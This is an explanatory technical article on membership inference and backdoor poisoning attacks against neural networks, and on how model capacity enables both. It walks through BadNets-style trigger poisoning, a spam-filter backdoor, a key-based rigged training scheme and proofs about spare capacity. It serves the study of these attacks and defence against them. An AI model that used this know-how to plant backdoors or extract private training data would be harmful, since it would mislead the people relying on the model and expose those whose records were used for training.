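# Membership Inference and Backdoor Attacks on Large Neural Networks: How Model Capacity Enables Both

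## What the two attacks are and why model capacity matters to both

In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's behavior to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model so that it gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, and otherwise works normally. Membership inference threatens the privacy of the people whose data was used to train the model, while a backdoor threatens anyone who relies on the model's answers. Both attacks seem to depend on the capacity of large neural networks to store far more than the general pattern their designers want them to learn. It is less settled how much of either attack this capacity explains.

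### Training, loss and confidence

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. For each input, it returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) call these probabilities confidence values in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

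The training algorithm compares the network's outputs on labeled examples with the correct labels, computes a penalty (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. The most common loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30.

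Developers want low loss on new inputs, so they hold back a test set to check for it. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data is overfitted. Training directly lowers the loss only on the training examples, so the model often behaves differently on those examples than on others, and a membership attacker looks for this difference.

Shokri and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on the clinical records of patients with a certain disease, perhaps to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who has a patient's record and can establish that it was in the training set then knows that the patient has the disease. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about a person because their record was in the training set, not what it reveals about people in general. If a model has learned a link between a visible trait and a genetic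 risk, for example, anyone can apply that link to any person, in the training set or not, and no useful model can avoid this.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates a backdoor with a spam filter. The attacker takes ordinary spam, adds a small mark such as an invisible pixel or a special character, labels the messages "not spam" and gets them into the training data. The filter learns to associate the mark with "not spam", so most spam with the mark gets through. Because the filter treats all other mail as before, its owner has little reason to suspect anything. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a similar real-world attack in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through, although it mentions no hidden mark.

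### The membership inference game

To measure an attack, researchers need fixed rules. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote membership inference down as a game, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use a close variant:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from some population of examples.
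2. The challenger trains a model on it.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a member, meaning an example from the training set. On tails, the challenger picks a non-member, a fresh example from the same population.
4. The attacker receives the example with its correct label, and may query the model.
5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess matches the coin.

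Members and non-members should come from the same source. If the members were records from one hospital and the non-members records from another, an attacker could tell them apart by recognizing which hospital a record came from, without using the model.

The attacker in this game does not influence training. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs; a "white-box" attacker also has the weights. Many attackers also collect their own data from the same population and train reference models on it (called "shadow models" in early papers). Because they know which examples these models were trained on, they can use them to learn how models tend to behave on members and non-members.

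An attacker usually computes a score for each example and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, uses the loss as the score and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. When members and non-members are equally likely, an accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2.

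A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

All of these averages can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 patients are in a hospital's training set and 100,000 other people live nearby, and compare two invented attacks on all of them:

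| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy in the game | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60% | 40% | 60% | 600 | 40,000 | 1.5% |
| Narrow | 1% | 0.001% | 50.5% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The broad attack has much higher overall accuracy, but a person it flags was almost certainly never a patient. The narrow attack exposes ten people's diagnoses with near certainty, even though its overall accuracy is close to that of random guessing.

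Carlini and colleagues found a real example of the broad sort of attack. They trained a network on half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and kept the other half as non-members. The simple loss attack reached 60% accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified none of the members. Only 48% of the pictures with the lowest 1% of losses were members, although the attack should be most certain about these. All of the pictures with the highest 1% of losses were non-members, so the attack could rule out membership but not establish it. This happens because some pictures are easy to classify whether or not the network trained on them. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains, an attack that ignores the difficulty of each example cannot tell an easy non-member from a hard member.

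Researchers now usually report the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. Much of the older work reports only accuracy or AUC, and a modest score on those metrics is consistent with either row of the table.

### What a backdoor attacker wants and controls

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, defines two aims for the attacker. The model must be as accurate on clean inputs as its user expects, or the user will reject it, and it must give the attacker's chosen output on inputs that carry the trigger. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. Neither number means much without the other. For example, a broken model that labels every picture "dog" has a perfect success rate for any trigger meant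 to produce that label.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put the same aims in symbols. Let Perf(*S* → *T*) be the average performance, on a set of examples *T*, of a model trained on *S*. Let *S\** be the training set after poisoning, and let τ be the operation that adds the trigger to an example and swaps in the attacker's label. The attacker wants

- Perf(*S\** → τ(*T*)) to be large, and
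- Perf(*S\** → *T*) ≈ Perf(*S* → *T*).

Backdoor attackers differ in what they control. Some can only insert or alter a small share of the training examples, typically around 1%, and the victim then trains the model honestly. In the harder "clean-label" version, they cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples. An attacker who runs the training on a customer's behalf can also change its settings, such as the size of each weight adjustment. The attacker may also set the weights directly, or upload a finished model to a public repository for others to download. In the usual data-poisoning case, the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later present it to the working model. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data. Membership inference can require only query access.

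Gu and colleagues also describe why backdoors are possible. An attacker free to redesign the model could run two networks in parallel, one for the normal task and one to detect the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the first network's output when the second detects the trigger. In practice the user fixes the design, so the attacker must fit the detector into the weights of the network that does the normal task. This is possible only if that network has enough spare capacity.

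A backdoor is different from an adversarial example, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an input, such as a photograph of a panda, and searches for a change too small for people to notice that makes an existing model give the wrong answer. Nobody has tampered with the model's training, so Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in honestly trained models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) adds that anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas the backdoors it constructs work only for the holder of a secret key. A malicious trainer can plant these backdoors even where honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples.

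### Expressivity and the random-label experiment

Expressivity, or capacity, is the range of functions a network can represent and, in practice, how much arbitrary data it can fit. The second sense is more directly relevant to the two attacks, and it draws heavily on *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016).

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proved that a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* examples, each described by *d* numbers. The network uses *d* weights to project the examples onto a line, which puts them in order. Just before each example on the line is a "hinge", a unit that outputs zero up to that point and rises after it. Each hinge affects only the examples after it, so the slopes can be set one at a time, each making the next example's label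 correct without changing the earlier ones. The positions and slopes of the hinges are the other 2*n* weights. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 2,352 numbers each after cropping, the total is 102,352 weights. One of the ordinary image networks in the same study had about 1.65 million.

A theorem of this kind guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To see what training does, Zhang and colleagues took standard image networks and replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so one picture of a frog might be labeled a truck and another a ship. They switched off regularization, the usual measures against overfitting, and left the other training settings unchanged. Because no pattern connects the images to their labels, a network can get the training labels right only by storing information about individual images.

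| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

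On CIFAR-10, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly or to within 1% of perfect, while accuracy on new images fell to 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the fit was less than perfect, though nobody had tuned the settings for the task. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those and still learned from the rest, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew.

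The result surprised people because older learning theory attributed good generalization to a model's inability to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that fitting the data perfectly so often does no harm. Practical capacity depends on the training procedure as well as on size. AlexNet, for example, failed to fit the random labels when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks also learn some structure in the images while memorizing random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the weights come to line up with the main directions in which the images vary, which can help when the network later trains on real labels.

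### The claim and its rivals

The random-label experiment suggests that both attacks rely on spare capacity, which a network has if it can fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs while still being right on normal ones. In ordinary training, some of that capacity is unintentionally used for memorization, which means storing information about particular examples beyond what the general pattern would give. Membership inference detects this information, while a backdoor attacker deliberately uses the same spare capacity to store the backdoor. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) similarly sorts attacks by direction, with poisoning going from data to model and membership inference from model to data.

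Each half of the claim has some theoretical support. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, prove for one simple kind of model that membership leakage grows with the number of parameters once there are many more parameters than examples. Manoj and Blum prove a link between a formal version of spare capacity and vulnerability to backdoors. If the claim holds for real networks, then with the data and training procedure fixed, larger models should leak more membership information and be easier to backdoor. The random-label experiment cannot settle this, because it shows that networks have the capacity to memorize, but a network trained on true labels may leave most of that capacity unused, and a backdoor may need very little of it. Later work on language models tries to measure this capacity directly, in bits per parameter.

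Overfitting is the oldest rival explanation to capacity, and people easily confuse the two. Capacity is a property of the network and its training procedure, whereas overfitting is a gap between performance on training data and on new data. A very large network can have a small gap. Yeom and colleagues show that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but that leakage can occur without it. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and cites evidence that overfitting is not responsible for memorization.

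Repetition in the training data may matter more than either. Wei and colleagues describe one definition of memorization based on how many training examples contain a string that an attacker can extract from the model. A string that appears in many examples may be common knowledge, such as a city's zip code, while one that appears in very few may be somebody's phone number. If repetition causes most of the leakage, removing duplicates should reduce it sharply in models of every size.

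The most serious rival explanation for backdoors is that the network is learning a useful feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving every label correct, and the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In another of their examples, adding a tennis ball to a picture pushes an ordinary ImageNet model, trained without any tampering, toward the class "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports trigger-like weaknesses in downloaded models whose training data was clean. On this view, a trigger is a feature like any other, and its strength is how much each additional training example containing it shifts the model's output. A rule as simple as "this mark means not spam" would then need very little capacity, and a small network might learn it as easily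 as a large one.

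## Proofs about membership leakage

### From the loss gap to an attack

A short proof by Yeom and colleagues connects overfitting to membership inference. Suppose that no example can have a loss above some constant *B*. The attacker takes the model's loss on an example, divides it by *B*, and answers "non-member" with that probability. True non-members then get the answer "non-member" with a probability equal to the average test loss divided by *B*. Members get it with a probability equal to the average training loss divided by *B*. The difference between the two is the membership advantage:

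advantage = (average test loss − average training loss) / *B*

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so *B* is 1. The attacker then answers "member" whenever the classifier is right, and the advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. If a classifier is right on all its training examples and 80% of new ones, the advantage is 0.2. This attack is no use for identifying any particular member, because it also flags 80% of non-members. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the theorem applies to it only if the attacker caps it.

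A large gap therefore guarantees some leakage, but a small gap does not rule it out. Yeom and colleagues prove the second point with a rigged training algorithm that shares secret keys with the attacker. For each training example and each key, the algorithm computes a random-looking extra input and label, and adds the pair to the training set. To test whether a record was in the training set, the attacker computes the same pairs from the record, submits the inputs to the model, and checks whether it returns the expected labels. With *k* keys and labels of *m* bits, a non-member passes this check by luck with probability 2^(−*mk*), which is about one in a million for two classes and 20 keys. Ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the extra ones, so the gap between training and test loss hardly changes, while the attacker's advantage comes close to 1.

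This construction resembles a backdoor, since the model stores hidden input-output pairs that only a key holder can find. It also needs spare capacity. Yeom and colleagues point out that many kinds of model could not hold the extra pairs and still generalize, but the deep image networks they trained this way could. The proof does not show that honest training leaks without overfitting, because the trainer colludes with the attacker. To guarantee safety, training has to limit how much any one example can change the model, as differential privacy does.

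### Why accurate models may have to memorize

The loss-gap proof takes the gap as given. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offers a reason why accurate models have one. He defines how far a training algorithm memorizes the label of a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

memorization = Pr[correct label after training on all the data] − Pr[correct label after training without this example]

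An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the model can learn to classify it from the other cats in the training set. A photograph of a hairless cat seen from behind might score near 1. The average label memorization score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, which is also the advantage of the right-or-wrong attack above. An example with an exact duplicate in the training set scores low even if the model has memorized it, because the copy remains when the example is removed.

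Feldman then argues that a learner cannot avoid this kind of memorization without losing accuracy:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, cover different species, angles and backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which gives the distribution its "long tail".
2. For many rare subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the label well until it has seen at least one example.
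3. In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. These lone examples are singletons.
4. Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/*n*. Each of these is likely to come up again in a test set of similar size, so memorizing its label improves accuracy. Others are outliers, so rare that memorizing them gains almost nothing.
5. A single example does not reveal which of the two it is. To avoid missing the useful singletons, the learner has to memorize the outliers too.

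The theorem puts a price on not doing so. Let α be the frequency of a subpopulation, which the learner does not know in advance, and let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)]

The factor α(1 − α)^(*n*−1) is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α turns up exactly once in *n* draws, so τ₁ is an average of α weighted by that chance. For every learning algorithm,

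expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each singleton the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and failing to fit the singletons raises the error by about 7 percentage points.

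The same reasoning applies to some mislabeled examples. If a singleton has the wrong label, the learner cannot detect the mistake from the rest of the data, so it should still predict that label as long as it is the most likely one. But when a mislabeled example comes from a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from its neighbors, and memorizing the error can do harm.

The argument depends on the second step. If a model can infer a rare example's label from the rest of its data, it does not need to memorize that example. Feldman notes that the subpopulations need not match human categories, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. A better representation could therefore shorten the tail. In follow-up experiments, he and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from standard image datasets lowered accuracy significantly. They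 also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image lowered the model's accuracy on the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

The theorem does not include the number of parameters. On this account, capacity allows a model to store its singletons, and a model too small to store them loses accuracy. How many singletons are worth storing depends on the data.

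### Tasks that force a model to store irrelevant details

Memorizing a label takes only a few bits, but *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* by Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proves that for some tasks an accurate model must store nearly everything about a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of these tasks, the examples are long strings of bits that fall into clusters, and the model has to name the cluster of a new string. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and each cluster fixes 100 of them. Two strings from the same cluster then agree on about 550 bits (the 100 fixed ones and half of the other 900), while two unrelated strings agree on about 500. A model that has seen only one string from a cluster cannot determine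 which 100 bits are fixed, so its best option is to keep the whole string and check new strings for unusually high agreement with it. It also has to pick the right cluster out of a great many, so it cannot discard most of the bits.

To state this precisely, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the exact distribution *P* that generated the data, but not the particular training set *X*. They measure how much the observer's uncertainty about *X* falls on seeing the model *M*:

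I(*X*; *M* | *P*) = H(*X* | *P*) − H(*X* | *M*, *P*)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Because the observer already knows *P*, anything they learn from the model is specific to this training set rather than part of the general pattern. The theorem shows that for *n* examples of *d* bits each, if a learner is close enough to the lowest achievable error, I(*X*; *M* | *P*) must be at least a constant fraction of *nd*, the size of the training set in bits. This holds for every training algorithm and every type of model.

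A second task resembles language modeling. Each subpopulation has its own hidden reference string, and each training example consists of the beginning of that string, possibly with errors, and the next bit. The learner does not know where a test input will stop, so any bit it has seen may be the answer. As a learner approaches the lowest achievable error, its model must contain essentially all the information in a large subset of the training examples.

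The proofs again depend on singletons. With as many equally common subpopulations as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. If the learner gets several examples from each subpopulation, it can compare them and discard the bits that vary. For some of the tasks, the model can then be exponentially smaller. The learner therefore has to memorize because it has too little data about each subpopulation. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), a follow-up, likewise concludes that memorization is necessary in high-dimensional settings of this kind when the learner has just one relevant example.

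A lower bound on the information a model stores does not show that an attacker can extract it, so Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data from the cluster task and attacked them with black-box queries. One attack, for instance, searched for the input that the model assigned to a given cluster with the highest probability. On average, they recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits. An attacker who can reconstruct a training example can also tell that it was a member, so these models leak much more than membership.

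The tasks are artificial, and the proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which is not true of language or images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the results to hold without that assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites image and language experiments in support of Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

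### A model in which more parameters mean more leakage

Unlike the work above, Tan and colleagues vary the number of parameters. They study linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Each example has *D* features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The true value *y* is a weighted sum of all *D* features plus random noise of variance σ². The model uses only the first *p* features, so it has *p* parameters, and it trains on *n* examples. When *p* is larger than *n*, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and training selects the set with the smallest weights overall.

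The attacker sees an input and the model's prediction for it, but not the true value. If the attacker also saw the true value, the attack would be trivial, because the model's error is zero on every member and almost never zero on anything else.

On a member, the prediction equals the recorded value *y*, noise included. Its variance is therefore the variance of *y* itself, however many parameters the model has. On a non-member, the prediction shrinks toward zero as parameters are added. The smallest weights that fit the data are a combination of the *n* training inputs, and in a space of *p* dimensions a new input is nearly perpendicular to all of them once *p* is much larger than *n*. For a typical input, whose squared length is *D* in total and *p* over the features the model uses, the formulas reduce to

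- member variance = σ² + 1
- non-member variance = *n* × [1/*D* + (1 + σ² − *p*/*D*) / (*p* − *n* − 1)]

Both kinds of prediction follow a bell curve centered on zero. When the members' curve is the wider one, the best possible attack answers "member" if the prediction is far enough from zero in either direction. For *n* = 400, *D* = 20,000 and σ = 1, the member variance is 2, and the formulas give:

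| Parameters *p* | Non-member variance | Membership advantage | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | Mean squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.98 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 3.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 28% | 2.18 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 64% | 2.00 |

At 800 parameters, the two curves are almost identical and the attacker can only guess. At 20,000 parameters, the non-members' predictions cluster so tightly around zero that a prediction of 1 or −1 almost certainly belongs to a member. This makes an attack on the larger model dangerous even if it identifies only some members.

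The last column separates the effect of capacity from that of overfitting. Training error is zero in every row, so the error on new data equals the loss gap. This gap shrinks as parameters are added, while leakage rises. Someone judging by the loss gap would therefore consider the largest of the three models the safest, although it leaks the most.

However, with only 400 examples and 20,000 relevant features, the largest model in this example has learned almost nothing that generalizes to new data. Its mean squared error of 2.00 is no better than that of a model that always predicts zero. It reproduces its training values and predicts roughly zero for everything else. Leakage does not rise steadily with the number of parameters, either. Just above *p* = *n*, predictions vary more on non-members than on members, which also reveals membership. The advantage then falls to zero at about *p* =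 2*n* and rises from there.

The formulas are exact only as *n*, *p* and *D* grow without limit, but simulations with 100 examples and 3,000 features closely matched them. Tan and colleagues also found by simulation that leakage grows with the number of parameters in three more complex models. In one, a hospital fits a curve to a patient's blood glucose measurements, and the attacker tries to work out from the curve whether the patient visited at a particular time. Another passes the inputs through a layer of random units like those in a neural network and trains only the final weights.

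### The dispute over regularization

Tan and colleagues prove that regularization can increase membership leakage in their linear model, even though it would be expected to reduce leakage that comes from fitting the training data too closely. They use ridge regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights with strength λ. When the model has many more parameters than training examples, membership advantage rises with λ. The penalty pulls predictions toward zero for both members and non-members, but it narrows the spread of predictions for non-members enough that the two groups become easier to tell apart.

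*A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping group, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It studies classifiers, and its attacker does know the correct label. Its theory assumes a few strong features that carry all the signal and many weak features unrelated to it. The weak features let the model fit noise in the training labels with little effect on new predictions, so a larger model can fit its training data exactly and still predict better. This makes the setting more realistic than the linear example above.

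With the strength of the ridge penalty held fixed, more parameters again mean more leakage. The paper proves that the advantage of an attacker who only applies a fixed threshold to the loss tends to 1 as the model grows. More parameters need not mean more leakage if the regularization grows along with the model. The researchers trained image, shopping-record and translation networks of various widths, using early stopping (ending the training before the network fits its data completely) as the regularizer. Among the image and shopping-record networks, the wider ones had lower test error when each was stopped at the same membership advantage, and leaked less when each was stopped at the same validation error (error on held-out data). The wider networks needed fewer passes over the data to reach the stopping point, and they appeared to learn the general structure faster than they memorized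 individual examples.

The two papers are compatible because they make different comparisons. The 2022 theorem compares weak and strong regularization in a model of one size. The "blessing" appears when models of different sizes are compared at equal accuracy, and their regularization can differ.

The analyses reach different conclusions about how a stronger ridge penalty affects a given model. It reduces leakage in the 2023 logistic regression analysis but can increase it in the linear model. Much of the difference comes from what the attacker knows. In the linear model without a penalty, an attacker who knew the true value would already have an advantage of essentially 1, so adding a penalty could not increase leakage. Ridge increases leakage there only for an attacker who has to rely on the spread of the predictions. An attacker who knows the label looks at how closely the model fits it,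 and a strong enough penalty loosens that fit. Regression and classification also differ in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

A parameter count alone therefore does not determine leakage. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained for the best validation error leaked more as they grew wider, as the capacity account predicts, but stopping the wider networks earlier was enough to make them leak less than the narrower ones. Tan and colleagues do not claim that this holds for every task or regularizer. They also found that leakage can keep rising with further training after test error has leveled off, because the losses on members and non-members keep diverging.

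### Provable attacks on shallow networks

Unlike linear regression, the simplest neural networks have one hidden layer, and *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves that a membership attack works on them. The proof starts from an earlier result about training that continues after a network has classified all of its training examples correctly. The weights keep growing, but their relative sizes settle toward a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that put the output for every training example on the correct side of zero by at least a fixed margin. The result does not guarantee that these weights are actually the smallest. At any such point, the weights are a combination of the training examples that lie exactly on the margin, so the network contains a kind of weighted record of its data.

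The membership attack assumes that the training inputs are long and nearly perpendicular, as a small number of random high-dimensional inputs tend to be. Under that assumption, with high probability, every training example lies exactly on the margin *m*. The network's output for an input **x** depends on how much **x** overlaps with each training example. A member overlaps strongly with its own copy in the training set, so its output has size *m*, while a new input overlaps very little with any training example, so its output is much smaller. The attacker can therefore identify members by querying the network and checking the size of the output, without knowing the label. An attacker who does not know *m* can estimate it by training reference models or get it from a single leaked training example.

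For standard normal data, the assumption requires the number of examples to stay below roughly the square root of the input dimension, so 20 examples need at least about 400 dimensions. In simulations, the attack also worked with far fewer dimensions. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on 20 examples from two overlapping clusters. At 100 dimensions, almost all new examples fell below the margin, and at 20 dimensions about 80% did. The networks classified at least 85% of new examples correctly, so they had also learned to generalize.

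For inputs that consist of a single number, the same paper proves that an attacker who knows the weights and the margin can also reconstruct training data. The output of such a network is a line with kinks. The attacker lists the points where the line crosses the margin, or where it bends if it runs flat along the margin. This gives a finite list of candidates, at least a quarter of which are training examples, however wide the network is. The proof also assumes that the weights are a local optimum of the margin problem and that at least one hidden unit is active on all the training data.

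As in the linear result, the trained model in these proofs responds strongly to inputs it has fitted and weakly to new inputs that are nearly perpendicular to them. The results differ in what they imply about capacity. In the linear model, each added parameter is also an added input feature, so capacity and input dimension increase together and the theorem cannot separate their effects. The shallow-network theorem does not include the number of hidden units. Its result depends on the number of examples relative to the input dimension, provided the network is large enough to fit the data. Tan and colleagues' simulation with random units is better evidence for a separate effect of capacity, because they kept the inputs at 5,000 numbers each, added only units, and still saw leakage rise.

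For deep networks, Tan and colleagues conjecture that any model that fits noisy training data exactly and also predicts well must reproduce the noise on its members and suppress it everywhere else, a difference an attacker can detect. This reasoning does not depend on linearity, but it does not predict how fast leakage should grow with model size. The margin result that Smorodinsky and colleagues build on extends to many deeper networks, but nobody has yet derived from it a usable description of what a network with more than two layers has stored. Their experiments on deeper networks and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did show similar behavior. Their theorem also requires a network that classifies every training example correctly, so it does not apply to a large model whose training ends before that point.

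## Proofs about backdoors

### Patches, success and spare capacity

Manoj and Blum prove a theorem that formalizes the idea that a backdoor needs spare capacity. It applies to classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. They assume that a true classifier *h\** labels every input correctly, and that the learner chooses from a set of classifiers *H* that includes *h\**. The learner may pick any member of *H* that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, a rule known as empirical risk minimization. They also assume that each label covers at least 2% of the data.

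In this framework, a trigger is a patch function, which changes an input without changing its true label:

*h\**(patch(*x*)) = *h\**(*x*)

Spam with an invisible mark is still spam, for example. The patch does not have to be hard to notice. The attacker knows *h\**, the distribution of the data and the set of permitted patches. They choose a patch and a target label *t*, draw *m* examples whose true label is not *t*, patch them, label them *t* and add them to the training set. The attack succeeds if it meets three conditions:

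1. Every added example has a true label other than *t*.
2. Some classifier in *H* makes no mistakes on the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. However many clean examples there are, with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's classifier answers *t* on at least a share 1 − ε of new patched inputs from the other class.

With enough clean data, the same classifier is also accurate on clean inputs.

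Manoj and Blum's "memorization capacity" is a formal version of spare capacity. *H* can memorize *k* disjoint sets of inputs on top of *h\** if, for each of the 2^*k* ways of labeling the sets, it contains a classifier that gives those labels and agrees with *h\** on clean data with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest *k* for which such sets exist. Clean inputs must fall in these sets with probability zero, because otherwise one of the two labels would cause errors on clean data.

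Using this spare capacity does not improve accuracy on the normal task, unlike the memorization in Feldman's argument. Spare capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension of *H*, a standard measure of capacity equal to the largest number of points that *H* can label in every possible way.

### A toy case

Suppose each input has three coordinates. On clean data, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are spread evenly over the square [−1, 1]², *x*₃ is always 0, and the label is the sign of *x*₁. A linear classifier multiplies the coordinates by three weights, adds the results and returns the sign of the total. The true classifier has weights (1, 0, 0), but the third weight makes no difference on clean data.

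The trigger adds 5 to *x*₃. With weights (1, 0, 1), the classifier labels every clean point correctly but labels every triggered point +1, because a triggered point's total is *x*₁ + 5, which is at least 4. Weights of (1, 0, −1) would instead label every triggered point −1. The class of linear classifiers can therefore give the triggered points either label without reducing clean accuracy, so it has a spare capacity of one set. The poisoned examples determine which label the triggered points get. For example, if the first two weights are 1 and 0, a poisoned example at (−0.6, 0.3, 5) with the label +1 rules out any third weight of 0.12 or less.

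The trigger needs the third coordinate. Without it, a patch could still change *x*₂ without affecting the true label, but clean points fill the whole range of *x*₂, so any nonzero weight on *x*₂ misclassifies some of them. For example, weights of (1, 0.25) give the clean point (0.2, −1) a total of −0.05 and therefore the wrong label.

### Spare capacity is sufficient and necessary

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if *H* can memorize at least one set that a permitted patch produces from inputs outside the target class. Some classifier then fits both the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. A standard result in learning theory guarantees that, for a class with finite VC dimension, any classifier that perfectly fits enough random examples will be right on nearly all new examples from the same source. Manoj and Blum apply this result separately to the clean data and the patched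 data. A spare capacity of *k* sets allows *k* backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

They also prove the converse, that no attack can meet the three conditions if the spare capacity is zero. If 5% of clean inputs fell in the region that the patched inputs occupy, a classifier that answered wrongly almost everywhere in that region would get nearly 5% of clean inputs wrong, and the attack would damage normal performance. A successful attack therefore needs a region that contains almost no clean inputs. In that case, *H* contains two classifiers, *h\** and the backdoored one, that agree on clean data and give opposite labels in the region. That makes the region a memorizable set, so the spare capacity is not zero.

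Manoj and Blum work out the spare capacity in three cases:

| Classifiers | Clean data | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, in *d* dimensions | Lie in a subspace of *s* dimensions, away from the boundary between the classes | At least *d* − *s* |
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin | Fill a convex region | 0 |
| Functions on an interval with up to *d* changes of sign | Fill the interval; the true classifier changes sign *s* times | At least (*d* − *s*)/2, rounded down |

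The toy case is like the linear row, with *d* = 3 and *s* = 2. In the halfspace row, two different boundaries through the origin always classify a wedge of the region differently, and clean data fall in that wedge. The last row shows that spare capacity can exist even when clean data fill the space, so unused input dimensions are only one source of it. A flexible enough function can reverse its answer at a single point with two changes of sign, and random clean inputs hit that point with probability zero.

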